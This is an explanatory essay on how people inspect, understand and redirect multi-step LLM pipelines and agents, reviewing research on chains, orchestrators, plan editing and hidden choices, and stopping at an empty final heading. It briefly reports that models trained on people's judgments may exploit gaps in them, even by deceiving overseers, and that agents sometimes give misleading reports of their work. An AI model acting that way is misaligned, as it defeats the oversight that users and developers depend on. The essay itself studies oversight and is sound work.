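# Keeping People in Control of Multi-Step AI Pipelines

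## LLM pipelines and what it means to control one

An LLM pipeline is a series of steps in which a large language model (LLM) does at least some of the work and the output of one step becomes the input to another. AI research assistants that read papers and coding tools that change many files at once run on such pipelines. Users write a request and get a result. In between, the pipeline makes many choices that the request left open, and users see few of them. Researchers in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, have worked since about 2022 on how people can see and change those choices in LLM pipelines.

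### A request in four steps

A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue the text it is given, which is called the prompt. A model can also produce a tool call, which is a structured request for something like a web search or a calculation. Ordinary software runs the call and adds the result to the model's next prompt.

A user might ask for a comparison of average tuition at ten universities. A developer could split the job into four steps. A search step finds each university's fee page. An extraction step copies the fees for each degree programme from those pages. A calculation step averages the fees within each university and ranks the ten. A writing step turns the ranking into a table and a page of prose. The calculation step doesn't need a language model, because a few lines of code average numbers more reliably.

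A pipeline is a chain if the developer fixes the steps and their order before the run. A chain can include automatic checks between steps, such as code that halts the run unless the extraction step has returned figures for all ten universities. *Building effective agents*, a developers' guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, calls fixed arrangements of this kind "workflows".

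An agent is a language model that chooses its own next action, instead of following such a list of steps, and uses tools to carry it out. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* breaks an agent down into a model, tools and instructions. Given the tuition request, an agent might take a series of steps that no developer planned: search, find that one university publishes its fees only as a PDF, open the PDF, fail to read it, and use a figure from a third-party website instead.

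Larger systems add an orchestrator, the component that divides a task among several agents and combines their work. Here it might assign one agent to each university. The subtasks then depend on the request rather than on a developer's list. Anthropic also classes this arrangement as a workflow, so the terms are used loosely. An orchestrator receives only what its agents report, and Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) warns that critical details are often dropped or summarized away after several such handoffs. For example, if a state university charges residents $12,000 and everyone else $38,000, an agent might report only "tuition: $12,000" and leave out the price that a user from another state would pay.

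### Inspecting, understanding and redirecting

Suppose that happens at two of the ten universities. Both drop to the bottom of the ranking, the text describes them as the most affordable, and the table looks as tidy as it would with the right numbers. Whether the user can do anything about it depends on three separate abilities: inspecting a step (seeing its input and output), understanding it (knowing what the output means and why the pipeline produced it), and redirecting it (changing what the pipeline does).

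A user can inspect a step's output without understanding it. For example, the interface may show the extraction step's full list of programmes and prices without labelling whose price each one is, so the user can't recognise the error even though it is on the screen.

Users also fairly often understand what a pipeline did but have no way to redirect it. For example, a note under the table might explain that the pipeline used resident prices wherever a page listed them first. The user then knows what went wrong but can only send a new request, which repeats all four steps and may go wrong somewhere else.

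A user can also redirect a pipeline blindly. For example, the user types "use out-of-state prices" into a chat box and receives a new table. The pipeline may have rerun the extraction step, or it may have rerun only the writing step and put a new heading over the old numbers. The user can't tell which without seeing the steps.

Transparency usually means how far a user can see and understand what a pipeline did and why. Steerability is how far the user can change what the pipeline does and get the change they intended. The blind redirection described above may not produce the intended change. *Conceptualizing the Relationship between AI Explanations and User Agency* (2023) lists four things that determine how much control a person has in an environment: whether relevant actions are available, how those actions relate to the outcome, whether the person can predict the outcome, and whether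 the person can trace an outcome to its cause. A chat box under the tuition table makes an action available but does little to provide the other three.

### User agency

User agency is a person's actual influence over decisions and their execution, which is different from the feeling of being in control. The literature has not always separated the two. *How does HCI Understand Human Agency and Autonomy?* (Bennett, Metatla and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 161 papers from 32 years of human-computer interaction research and found explicit definitions of agency or autonomy in only 58. Eighty papers dealt only with material influence, 46 only with experience, and 33 with both. Some noted that people can feel agency over events they had no causal influence over.

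The same review separates execution, meaning personal involvement in doing a task, from decision, meaning choice about it. Someone who delegates a tuition comparison to a pipeline gives up execution on purpose, to avoid visiting ten fee pages, but also gives up the decision about which price counts as tuition. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) describes this as normal with agents, because agents interpret vague requests and users therefore hand over considerable authority over how a task is done along with the task itself. People seem to care about the difference. Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) made distinct judgements about how much work an AI should execute, how closely people should stay involved, how much the AI should lead, and who should hold authority over consequential decisions.

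The user can still throw the report away, but *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) argues that being able to accept or refuse what an AI made is not enough to give a person control over what it does. This seems right, because a veto over the finished report doesn't let the user choose which price goes into it, and a user who doesn't know about the two prices has no reason to use the veto.

Asking users whether they feel in control won't settle the matter either. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) reports two online experiments in which people gave a computer an instruction and watched it act. The second experiment's analysis included 47 participants. When a participant pressed a key, a synthetic voice spoke the command "left" or "right", and a ghost on the screen moved that way to win or lose points. In one condition,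 participants chose the direction with an arrow key, while in the other they pressed the space bar and the computer picked a direction at random.

The experimenters measured the immediate feeling of agency indirectly, by asking participants to estimate time gaps, because people tend to perceive the gap between a voluntary action and its effect as shorter than it is. Participants underestimated the gap between their key press and the voice by about 42 milliseconds on average, after a correction for the gap's true length. They did not underestimate the gap between the voice and the ghost's movement. They therefore felt agency over the computer's first response but not over what followed, whether or not they had chosen the direction. When asked explicitly, however, participants mostly said they had caused the movement if they had picked the direction, and mostly said they hadn't if they had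 pressed the space bar.

The ghost game is very different from a pipeline. Anyone could see whether the ghost moved as commanded, and under those conditions people's judgement of their influence tracked their real influence. A user reading a tuition report has no comparable way to see how the request shaped the result, so there is less reason to trust the user's judgement there. *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (2026) argues that people's sense of agency in creative work with AI does not reliably track their individual contributions. Studies that report only how much control people felt therefore don't establish how much control they had.

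### Supervising the outcome or the process

People can oversee a pipeline by giving feedback on its final results, which is called outcome supervision, or on its intermediate steps, which is called process supervision. Process supervision relies on steps that people can understand. Both terms come from discussions of how to train language models, but they also apply to the use of finished systems.

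In *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues at Ought, the organization that developed the research assistant Elicit, argued for supervising the process. One of their reasons was that some results can't be judged apart from the method that produced them. The quality of a long-range forecast depends on its assumptions, evidence and reasoning, so feedback that ignores these will favour forecasts that look good. They also worried that a model trained on people's judgments of its results has an incentive to exploit gaps in those judgments, in the extreme case by deceiving the people who make them. The tuition table is a mild example of the first problem, because it passes any check of the result alone by a reader who doesn't already know the prices.

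Their method, iterated decomposition, runs as follows:

1. Split the task into a minimal set of subtasks that a model can do.
2. Run the resulting pipeline on test cases with known correct answers.
3. Score the results.
4. For each failure, look at the inputs and outputs of every subtask and find the one at fault.
5. Improve that subtask, for instance by splitting it further or rewriting its prompt, and go back to the second step.

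To make the fourth step practical, they built ICE, a viewer that records every function call in a run and displays the calls as a tree. Clicking a call shows its exact prompt and output, even in runs with thousands of model calls.

One of their test tasks was to read a report of a clinical trial and determine whether the trial used a placebo and, if so, what it was. The pipeline then in use at Elicit had two steps: one model picked the most relevant paragraph and another answered from it. It answered the yes-or-no question correctly for 71% of 48 trials and described the placebo correctly for 25% of 20. All 14 trials it misclassified had used a placebo, and the traces showed that the selection step had missed the clearest passage in each one, so a better prompt for the answering model would have helped little. Reppert and colleagues instead changed how the pipeline gathered evidence. The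 new version asked the yes-or-no question about each paragraph separately and drew descriptions from several paragraphs. Accuracy rose to 98% on the yes-or-no question and 65% on the descriptions.

The traces also showed that a branch the researchers had added contributed almost nothing. It imitated their own way of reading a trial report by listing the groups of patients first. A crude search for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" reached 94% on the yes-or-no question, though only 10% on the descriptions, so part of the gain was possible with a much simpler method.

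This is persuasive evidence that seeing the steps helps someone find a fault. But the supervisors were the pipeline's developers and always had the correct answers to hand. The person who asked about tuition has neither advantage. Checking steps also takes labour. Reppert and colleagues cite earlier work on maths word problems in which feedback on the process improved the reasoning but needed more human labelling than feedback on answers. They expected that, without better tools, training on outcomes would eventually perform better.

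### Chaining as a way to give users control

Pipelines of several programs are an old technique in language processing. Giving ordinary users control of the steps in an LLM pipeline is a more recent idea, which Wu, Terry and Cai (2022) named in *AI Chains*. They borrowed from crowdsourcing, where people who commission work had long divided large jobs into small tasks for many workers.

The language models of the time did badly on broad requests. They made mistakes in multi-step reasoning, repeated themselves in long texts, and responded unpredictably to small changes in wording. In Wu and colleagues' running example, a user wants to turn a blunt paragraph of feedback on Alex's presentation skills into a friendly one with suggestions for each problem. Given a single prompt, the model produced an impersonal response that left some problems without a concrete suggestion. Their chain used the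 same model three times: to split the feedback into separate problems, to generate suggestions for each, and to combine everything into a paragraph.

They reviewed 73 existing demonstrations to find out what kinds of step a model could manage in one go, and distilled eight primitive operations. Classification sorts or checks the input. Three operations get new material from the model. A factual query asks for a fact, generation asks it to invent something freely, and ideation asks for a list of ideas. The other four rework existing text. Information extraction pulls out particular items, rewriting converts one form into another, "split points" breaks a text into a list, and "compose points" merges a list into a text. The tuition pipeline is mostly extraction and composition, with a search tool at the start and a calculator in the middle.

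The interface drew the chain as a flow chart and let people intervene at three levels. They could reword the prompt of one step, which affected only that step. They could edit the text passed between steps, and later steps would then work from the edited version. Or they could add, remove and reconnect steps. The editable texts are an early form of the intermediate artifact, a representation of choices made partway through, designed for a person to review and change. In the tuition example, a user could edit the text between steps to correct $12,000 to $38,000 in two places, then run the last two steps again.

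Wu and colleagues tested this on 20 employees of a large software company, none of them machine-learning specialists. Each person did the same task twice, once with a ready-made chain and once with a plain text box connected to the same model. The task was either rewriting the feedback on Alex or making English-French flashcards for a trip to Paris. Half of the participants used the chain first. Two outside raters compared each person's two results without knowing which interface had produced which. One rater preferred the chain's result 85% of the time and the other 80%, which the paper reports as about 82% overall. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their control at 6.2 with the chain and 4.5 with the text box.

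Logs of what people did are better evidence of influence than those ratings, which measure a feeling. With the text box, 51% of runs were repeats in which the user changed nothing and hoped for a better result, compared with 36% with the chain. When people did make changes, 77% of those changes in the chain refined the model's text, compared with 41% in the text box, where users more often deleted the output and started over. Part of the reason was that a chain limits the damage an edit can do. One participant who tried to rebuild the chain inside the text box ended up with one long, tangled prompt and was "very nervous to edit anything" because they couldn't foresee the effect on the final result.

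Chains also had drawbacks. Nine of the 20 participants found them more complex and slower to learn. Four found it harder to tell how a change in one place would affect the end result. Three preferred the text box for exploring. Wu and colleagues suspected that some of these problems arose because participants were using someone else's breakdown of the task, and most participants did work more fluently with chains they had modified. Fifteen proposed at least one change to the structure, and 11 got one working.

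The study is small, and the researchers designed both chains for the tasks they tested, so it shows that a good chain works better than a text box but provides little evidence about a mediocre one. The advantage in quality also depended on the model, LaMDA, a Google system roughly on a par with GPT-3. Current models can write a friendly three-point review from one prompt. The findings about control probably hold up better with newer models, because they depend on having separate, editable steps rather than on the model being weak.

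### The design of the steps passes to the model

Someone still had to design the chain, and many people did not know where to begin on an empty canvas. ChainBuddy, a research system from 2024, uses language models to design the chain (Zhang and Arawjo, 2025). It is an assistant inside ChainForge, a visual tool for testing prompts and models. The user describes a goal in a chat, such as finding out how different personas affect a model's answer to a maths problem. The assistant replies with a form of up to three questions, which the user can answer or skip. When the user presses a button, a planner agent breaks the goal into tasks, other agents fill in one component each, and a last group connects the components. A working pipeline appears on the canvas ten to twenty seconds later, and the user can edit every part of it.

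Six experts rated the pipelines that ChainBuddy built from 27 test requests, with two experts rating each pipeline. The average was 4.09 out of 5, where a 4 meant one or two minor, easily fixed problems. Zhang and Arawjo then had people build pipelines with and without ChainBuddy. With it, participants reported less workload and more confidence, and independent experts rated their pipelines significantly higher. But participants rated their own success about the same either way.

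This last result matters for control because people could inspect and edit every step, yet did not seem able to tell a better pipeline from a worse one when both were their own. Zhang and Arawjo drew a link to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with little skill at something also misjudge how well they do it, and warned of over-reliance on the assistant. Users of *AI Chains* had at least started from a structure that researchers had thought through for the task, whereas ChainBuddy's users had to judge one that a model had just produced, when they had not been able to work out the right structure themselves. This is a small case of what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation, in which a person must still check the work but no longer gets the practice needed to check it.

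ChainBuddy finished its design before anything ran, whereas orchestrated agents create their steps during the run. In *Magentic-One* (2024), a system for open-ended work with files and websites, a lead agent called the Orchestrator plans the task, directs four specialized agents, keeps a ledger of progress, and recovers from errors as they occur. The specialized agents operate tools such as a web browser, a file browser and a command line. A user who wants a say in the steps beforehand needs a separate display of the plan, such as a plan graph, which shows the subtasks with arrows between them.

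Such systems are now ordinary products. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, has a feature called dynamic workflows, in which the model writes a script that runs dozens to hundreds of agents in the background. The documentation, *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, compares this with the tool's other modes by "who holds the plan". In the other modes, a model decides turn by turn what happens next, while in a dynamic workflow the script determines this. The script's variables hold the intermediate results, and only the final answer reaches the main conversation. This resembles a chain in that the logic is in place before the run, except that a model now writes it.

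People can't review every step at this scale. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes how the developer Jarred Sumner used the feature to translate Bun, a large piece of programming infrastructure, from one programming language to another. The work covered roughly 750,000 lines in eleven days, with hundreds of agents running in parallel and two reviewers on each file. A person checking every line would have had to read about 68,000 lines a day.

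Users still have some control. In most settings, Claude Code shows the planned phases and asks for approval before at least the first run, and the user can read the script before approving. During the run, a progress view lists each agent's instructions, recent tool calls and result, and the user can pause the run or stop or restart a single agent. But the script is in JavaScript, so a user who doesn't program may understand very little of it. And a user who approves a tuition comparison based on the phases "search, extract, calculate, write" still hasn't decided which price counts as tuition.

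## How automation hides steps and removes choices

A user who approves the phases "search, extract, calculate, write" has given up a decision without noticing, and the same can happen at any later point in a run. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at Microsoft and the Allen Institute for AI, was an early attempt to list the reasons. It describes twelve problems, drawn from building agents and from earlier research rather than from a user study. Three concern what users need to tell an agent: the goal, their preferences about how to reach it, and what the agent should do differently next time. Five concern what users need to learn from the agent: what it can do, what it is doing, what it will do next, whether it reached the goal, and what side effects it caused. The other four apply throughout: how users can verify an agent's behaviour,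 how to keep that behaviour consistent, how much detail to show, and which past interactions the agent should take into account.

In one example, an agent receives the destination and meeting times for a business trip but plans a holiday, with scenic flights and a luxury resort far from the meeting. Models have improved a lot since 2024 and would be less likely to make that mistake. But a better model still has to decide whatever the request leaves open, and the user may not find out what it decided.

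### The request changes before the work starts

According to OpenAI's developer guide *Deep research*, ChatGPT's deep research feature, which searches the web and writes a long report, handles a request in three stages. One model asks the user clarifying questions. A model then rewrites the request and the answers into a longer, more detailed prompt. Finally, the research model starts work from the rewritten prompt. OpenAI explains that the research model expects complete instructions and won't ask for missing information.

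Users can influence the new prompt by answering the clarifying questions, but none of the three stages includes a step for them to approve it. If the rewriting model changed "compare average tuition" to "compare published undergraduate tuition for state residents", the research model could follow its instructions perfectly and still answer a question the user didn't ask.

An experiment with image models gives some idea of how much silent rewriting can worsen results. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, gave 1,893 people at least ten attempts each to reproduce a target picture by writing prompts. One group used DALL-E 2, another used its successor, DALL-E 3, and a third used DALL-E 3 with a language model that rewrote each prompt before the image model received it. OpenAI's interface for developers rewrote prompts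 this way by default at the time, and the participants did not know about it. The researchers generated ten images from every prompt and measured their average similarity to the target.

DALL-E 3 produced closer copies of a target image than DALL-E 2. Running prompts written for the old model on the new one achieved only about half of the improvement. The other half came from people changing how they wrote prompts once they saw what the new model could do. Automatically rewriting people's prompts erased 58% of the total improvement, probably because people learn to steer a model by changing a few words and watching what happens, which is harder when the system changes the words too.

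Copying a picture is an unusual task, though. The participants knew exactly what they wanted, so any detail the rewriting model invented was likely to be wrong. Someone with only a vague idea of a picture might welcome the additions. Showing users the rewritten prompt would let them catch some unwanted changes, although designers can get lost in long generated prompts.

### Choices that users don't know about

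Bansal and colleagues describe asking ChatGPT to chart features from a real dataset about leaves. It used simulated data instead. A user is unlikely to specify "use the real data" in such a request, because most people wouldn't realize there was a choice.

Other hidden choices have several reasonable answers. Statisticians use the phrase "garden of forking paths" for the decisions analysts make, such as which unusual values to exclude and which other factors to adjust for. Different decisions can lead to opposite conclusions. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), AI agents each received the same dataset, a hypothesis and a definition of the quantity to estimate, then worked without supervision. Even with such a precise request, they differed in how many variables they adjusted for, which regression method they used, how they calculated uncertainty, and whether they pooled data from different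 periods.

Reading the final report doesn't reliably reveal the choices an agent made. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), researchers gave agents personas with different beliefs and asked them to analyse the same data. In political science, public health, psychology and biology, the agents often reported opposing conclusions that tended to match their assigned beliefs. Yet 86% of the reports passed an AI review of their methods, and 78% passed review by a majority of independent human experts. Each analysis may have been defensible on its own, so the reviewers weren't necessarily careless. But a user who receives one such report can't tell that another defensible analysis would have reversed its conclusion.

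Running many agents on the same question can at least expose their disagreements. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) reports on 150 agents that tested six hypotheses using ten years of trading data for one investment fund. Their results moved much closer together after they saw the highest-rated reports, but some differences remained because several choices were still defensible, and someone still has to choose between them. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) warns that showing people too many alternatives, or poorly justified ones, can overwhelm them and hide effects that matter.

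### Information lost between agents

Agents summarize their work for one another because passing on everything they read would overload the next agent. The agent writing the summary has to judge what the next one needs, and sometimes gets this wrong.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a supervising agent that wrongly told another agent to log in to a service with an email address. The second agent had read in the service's documentation that the username was a phone number, but it didn't pass this on. It used the email address anyway, and the login failed.

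That case belongs to a taxonomy of failures that Cemri and colleagues built from the logs of multi-agent systems. Human experts developed the categories from a smaller set of logs, and a language model then applied them to a larger set. The resulting dataset covers 1,642 runs from seven software frameworks, and the taxonomy has 14 kinds of failure in three groups. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) matches each group to a place where people could add a check.

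| Group | Share of failures | Example | Place for a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | About 44% | An agent repeats a step that it has already finished | The task and role given to each agent |
| Misalignment between agents | About 32% | An agent doesn't pass on something that another agent needs | The handoffs between agents |
| Task verification | About 24% | A final check confirms that code compiles but doesn't test what it does | The standard for calling the task finished |

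The runs used models from 2024 and 2025, so the shares have probably changed. The taxonomy is more useful as a guide to where faults can occur. It also suggests that improving the model won't remove all of them, because some come from how developers divided the work.

These faults are hard to notice from outside. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, found that faulty runs often finish without a clear error signal. The user receives a completed result in the usual format. *The Ineliminable Anchor* adds that a system can fail even when each component works as designed, so checking every agent separately does not replace checking the whole system.

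### Output that arrives too fast to read

The logs that Cemri and colleagues studied by hand averaged more than 15,000 lines each. At one line per second, reading one would take over four hours. The sources used by OpenAI's deep research can also take hours to review. OpenAI says the tool can draw on hundreds of sources and take tens of minutes. A person who spent three minutes on each of 200 sources would need ten hours.

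Products hide some steps by showing users less. ChatGPT's deep research uses a second model to summarize the first model's written reasoning, according to OpenAI's *deep research* system card. This makes the reasoning readable, but the user has to rely on one model's account of another's work, and agents sometimes give misleading reports.

Speed also makes the ability to intervene less useful. If a user is still reading the output of the third step when the pipeline finishes the ninth, a stop button can't prevent steps four through nine. The pipeline may also have changed its plan without notifying the user. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control. This seems right, since users also need to know when to press the button.

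### Errors that later steps build on

If a pipeline has ten steps, each is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, all ten will be right about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). For the whole run to be right 95% of the time, each step would have to be right about 99.5% of the time.

A user who sees only the end of a faulty run has ten steps to search for the fault. The first five steps are all correct in 0.95⁵, or about 77%, of runs, so a reliable check after step five exposes an error in the other 23% before later steps build on it. If someone corrects those errors, the share of runs that finish without an error rises from 60% to 77%. If a fault still appears at the end, the user has only the last five steps to search.

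Errors often cluster because the same model makes the same mistake at several steps. If ten agents collect prices from ten universities and all take "tuition" to mean the price for residents, one misunderstanding produces many wrong figures. The 60% figure assumes that steps fail independently. If all ten steps always succeed or fail together, the whole run is right 95% of the time. If no two steps ever fail in the same run, it is right only 50% of the time. The real figure could be anywhere from 50% to 95%.

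Clustering raises the chance of a flawless run but makes errors harder to catch. If all ten agents make the same mistake about tuition, a user who compares their results may be reassured by the agreement. A checking step that uses the same model may repeat the mistake, and then it isn't the reliable check that the calculation assumes. Zhu and Cai list correlated failure among the drawbacks of dividing work between agents.

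Later steps can also depend more directly on earlier ones. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a sequential pipeline that had to estimate a probability. Its later stages never checked whether the earlier stages had supplied any real evidence, and the pipeline still gave a confident answer.

A later step may instead repair an earlier error, so a run can contain a mistake and still reach the right answer. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured how often this happens when agents debate a question over several rounds. They made their own taxonomy because they thought earlier ones, including Cemri and colleagues', didn't describe communication between agents in enough detail. They ran 7,300 tasks, including medical, financial and coding problems, and built the taxonomy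 from 3,211 debates that lasted more than one round and ended with a wrong answer. To test the categories, they asked people who hadn't seen the taxonomy to describe the errors in 200 failed debates, and 93.4% of the errors they found fitted one of its detailed labels.

They also examined 500 debates that ended with the right answer and found at least one error in 91.2% of them. Reasoning errors occurred in 35% of both successful and failed debates. The largest difference was that a wrong framing of the problem persisted in 60% of failed debates and 8% of successful ones. Agents that agreed too early were also more likely to ignore later corrections.

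Increasing the number of agents from three to seven did not significantly reduce failures, but letting agents look up documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that required combining several facts. The study used open-weight models, some of them small, so stronger models may recover more often. Debating agents also get several chances to correct one another, unlike agents in a simple chain. Still, the results are a good reason to add a check while someone can question how the task is framed. In the tuition example, a person would ask which price counts before ten agents start looking for it.

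### What developers disclose

Users can inspect and stop only what a product allows them to. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents, using public information available up to the end of 2025. It records 45 items about each agent, including its tools, approval requirements and safety testing.

Ten of the 30 agents showed detailed traces of their actions and visible reasoning. Six showed only summarized reasoning, without a detailed record of their tool use. Twelve either offered no usage monitoring or only told users when they had reached a limit. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the agents. Four had no documented way to do this, even though they could act without supervision. With five agents, users couldn't easily intervene or steer after sending a request and had to wait for the agent to finish.

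Some business products move the user's control to the setup stage. A company chooses triggers, actions and restrictions in a visual editor, and the agent then runs whenever a trigger occurs, such as the arrival of an email. Six of the products needed no human involvement during a run. The person whose email starts a run may never have seen the editor.

Information about safety was even scarcer. Staufer and colleagues found nothing public for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries, and 25 of the 30 agents had no published results from internal safety tests. They didn't test the products, so some may have undocumented stop buttons, and developers have changed many of the products since. Only four of the developers they contacted replied with substantive comments. Still, customers comparing agents have much the same public information, and for many products it doesn't cover basic questions about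 control.

### Which decisions people want to keep

People don't object to every loss of control. In *Helping Me Versus Doing It for Me*, Nishal, Lee and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 science journalists with freelance experience about writing pitches, the short proposals that freelancers send to editors. They showed each journalist mock-ups of four AI writing tools: a general chat assistant, a tool that broke the work into small tasks, one that criticized a draft, and one that wrote a whole pitch based on the journalist's interests and past work.

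Most of the journalists were happy to delegate searches, such as for datasets, earlier coverage of a topic, or outlets that were accepting pitches. They also welcomed criticism of a draft, provided they could accept or reject each suggestion. But they wanted to decide for themselves which findings to use and how to present them, so in Bennett and colleagues' terms they gave up execution but kept the decision.

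Ten of the 20 ranked the criticism tool first. Five preferred the tool that wrote whole pitches, but they valued it for finding opportunities rather than for its drafts. Nearly all rejected generated text for the important parts of a pitch, because they worked out what the story was about by writing the first draft. Some also worried about losing skill. Editing a generated draft might not save time either. One journalist said checking it against a scientific study was "way harder than reading the study and then writing your own".

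Several journalists also thought that seeing an AI's headline or angle early would make it harder to come up with alternatives. One felt that an angle from a machine would seem like the correct answer, while ideas on a whiteboard would all seem to have equal potential. Users can lose control this way even when the interface leaves every choice open. Someone who receives a finished tuition table has a similar problem, because they may not think to compare anything outside its columns.

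The journalists were reacting to mock-ups, so the study shows what they thought they would want, not what they would do with a working tool on a deadline. Some expected to compromise when they were tired, short of money or writing a routine story. Freelancers also have to prove their skill with every pitch, which probably makes them more protective of their writing than other people would be. Their willingness to delegate searching may not transfer to other tasks either, because in the tuition example, the search for prices contains the most important decision.

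### Reasons to hide steps

Showing every step would defeat much of the purpose of a pipeline. People use pipelines to save time, and reading all the intermediate output can take longer than doing the task. Nearly half of the participants in Wu and colleagues' study found even a short chain more complex than a text box. Bansal and colleagues argue that an agent that drafts routine emails adds work without giving the user useful control if it asks about tone, length and recipients every time, even though the user has already made those preferences clear. They also note that very detailed instructions can stop an agent from exploring other solutions or recovering from a failure.

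Some steps also carry little risk. OpenAI's deep research models don't support human approval for the search and document-fetching tools that developers connect to them. OpenAI reasons that these tools only read information, so review would add little. Skipping approval makes sense if the goal is to prevent unwanted actions, but it doesn't help a user who wants to know which price an agent took from a page.

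Fewer controls can give people more influence over what they care about. Most of the journalists preferred tools with fixed tasks or criteria to an open chat, because writing prompts distracted them from the pitch. A pipeline could similarly hide its searches and file conversions and show users only the choices that would change the answer. For the tuition request, the user might answer a single question about residency while the other steps run unseen.

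Those choices are hard to identify. A model can't prompt the user about the two prices if it hasn't detected them. Users also disagree about what counts as routine. Most of the journalists considered finding an outlet busywork, but one enjoyed it as a puzzle and might not want a tool to solve it.

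## Editing the plan before it runs

A user who reads a model's plan may spot a choice that the model has missed. Co-planning, in which a person and a model draft and revise a plan together, gives the user that opportunity before the pipeline has done any work. It usually has four steps:

1. The model turns the request into a draft plan. For the tuition comparison, the draft might be "search, extract, calculate, write".
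2. The user reads the draft and changes it, either by editing a step or by typing an instruction such as "use out-of-state prices".
3. The system checks that the parts still fit together, because a changed step may no longer produce what a later step needs.
4. The user accepts the plan, and the pipeline runs it.

The main reason to edit a plan before it runs is to save time. Changing a line takes seconds, while a user who finds the wrong prices in a finished report has to wait for another run. *AgentClick* (2026), a review tool for agents run from a text terminal, lets users refine long plans for the same reason.

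### Plans written as lists

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that adds a user interface to a version of Magentic-One. The prototype's plans are lists of steps, each with a title, some details and the name of the agent that will do it. For example, a request for a spreadsheet of recent papers on a topic becomes a two-step plan in which a web agent collects the papers' details and a coding agent writes the file. Unlike Claude Code's scripts, the steps are in plain language, but they are somewhat less flexible.

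If a request seems unclear, the Orchestrator asks a question before drafting a plan. The user can edit the draft directly, comment on it in a chat box or ask for a new one. The Orchestrator then produces an updated plan for another review, and nothing runs until the user accepts the plan.

Mozannar and colleagues expected editing the plan to help in four ways. A draft plan can reveal that the user and the agent understood the request differently. Users can add what they know about how to do the task. For example, someone buying a laptop charger may know that only the manufacturer's website sells the official one, while the agent was going to search Amazon. People may also be better planners than the agent in some fields. And a user who knows the plan can follow the run without watching it so closely.

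The plan also organizes most of what happens later in Magentic-UI. A progress bar shows which step is running, and the interface groups the agents' actions by step. Users can pause the run, type a correction or take over the web browser. The Orchestrator can also assign steps to the user, such as solving a CAPTCHA, just as it does to the agents, though its instructions tell it to try the agents first. If it needs a new plan partway through, it asks the user to approve the change.

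Some actions need approval too. Developers label each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. Uploading a file always triggers a request for approval, and scrolling never does. Clicking a button might be irreversible, so a separate language model decides whether to ask. After the run, users can check the answer by reviewing the recorded actions and screenshots or asking follow-up questions. They can also save the plan for similar tasks. Users can run several tasks at once, and the interface marks the ones that need attention.

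To test whether this involvement helps, Mozannar and colleagues had a language model play the user on 162 questions from GAIA, a set of problems that require web browsing, files or code. Magentic-UI answered 30.3% correctly on its own. It answered 42.6% correctly when the simulated user ran on a stronger model, and 51.9% when the simulated user ran on the same model as the agents but had a human-written solution plan for each question. Knowledge of the task therefore helped more than a stronger model did, which fits the idea that users contribute what they know.

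The test is weaker evidence about plan editing in particular, because the simulated users could also help during the run and gave their own answer if Magentic-UI had none. The simulated user with the solution plans gave its own answer in 18% of tasks.

Twelve people then used the system for an hour. Each ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting recipes and working out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Seven edited plans to add their own preferences, and several found this easy. But three complained that the system ignored some of their changes, and five found the plans wordy or said single steps combined several ideas.

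The aquarium task produced an error similar to the one in the tuition report. The system assumed that one participant didn't live in Washington state and looked up prices accordingly. The participant caught this while the task was running. Another participant noticed that the system wasn't taking prices from the aquarium's official website, but was "just gonna trust it".

A plan may be too short to reveal this kind of assumption. On three of the four benchmarks that Mozannar and colleagues used, the median plan had two steps. A tuition plan that short would contain nothing about residency for the user to correct. A more detailed plan might mention residency, but participants already found the plans wordy, and users may skim a longer one.

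### Planning and running in turns

Some choices only become visible once there are results. In *Cocoa*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024) therefore argued against finishing the plan before starting the work. Their system puts the plan inside the document where a scientific researcher keeps project notes. The researcher highlights a question, picks one of several proposed plans and assigns each step to the agent or to themselves. They can run one step at a time, correct its output and then change the rest of the plan. In the tuition example, the user could run only the extraction step, notice two prices for one university and add a step that separates them.

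Cocoa automatically checks whether an edited plan still makes sense. Suppose one step lists important papers and the next searches for related ones. If the user changes the first step to list prominent authors instead, the search has no papers to start from. Cocoa detects this, removes the later steps and writes new ones. Some users wanted to keep the old steps because the results were still useful.

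Sixteen researchers tried Cocoa and an ordinary chat interface connected to the same agent, using open questions from their own projects. They edited 28 of the 86 steps they completed with Cocoa and reassigned 15. On a five-point scale, the median rating for being able to steer the system was 4 with Cocoa and 3 with the chat, and nobody rated Cocoa lower. Ease of use did not differ significantly.

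They also spent less of the session just looking at output (34%, compared with 54% in the chat) and more of it changing the output. They had more influence over the work, yet they rated the two systems equally useful, at least within a session of about 25 minutes. The chat had neither an editable plan nor editable results between steps, so the comparison can't show which of these made the difference.

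In the lab, most participants gave nearly every step to the agent, partly out of curiosity and partly because time was short. Seven of them then used Cocoa for a week on their own projects and kept more steps for themselves, often strategic decisions, close reading of papers and the main idea of the project. This resembles the division of labour the science journalists wanted, and it suggests that short lab studies may underestimate how much of the work people want to keep.

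### Plans drawn as graphs

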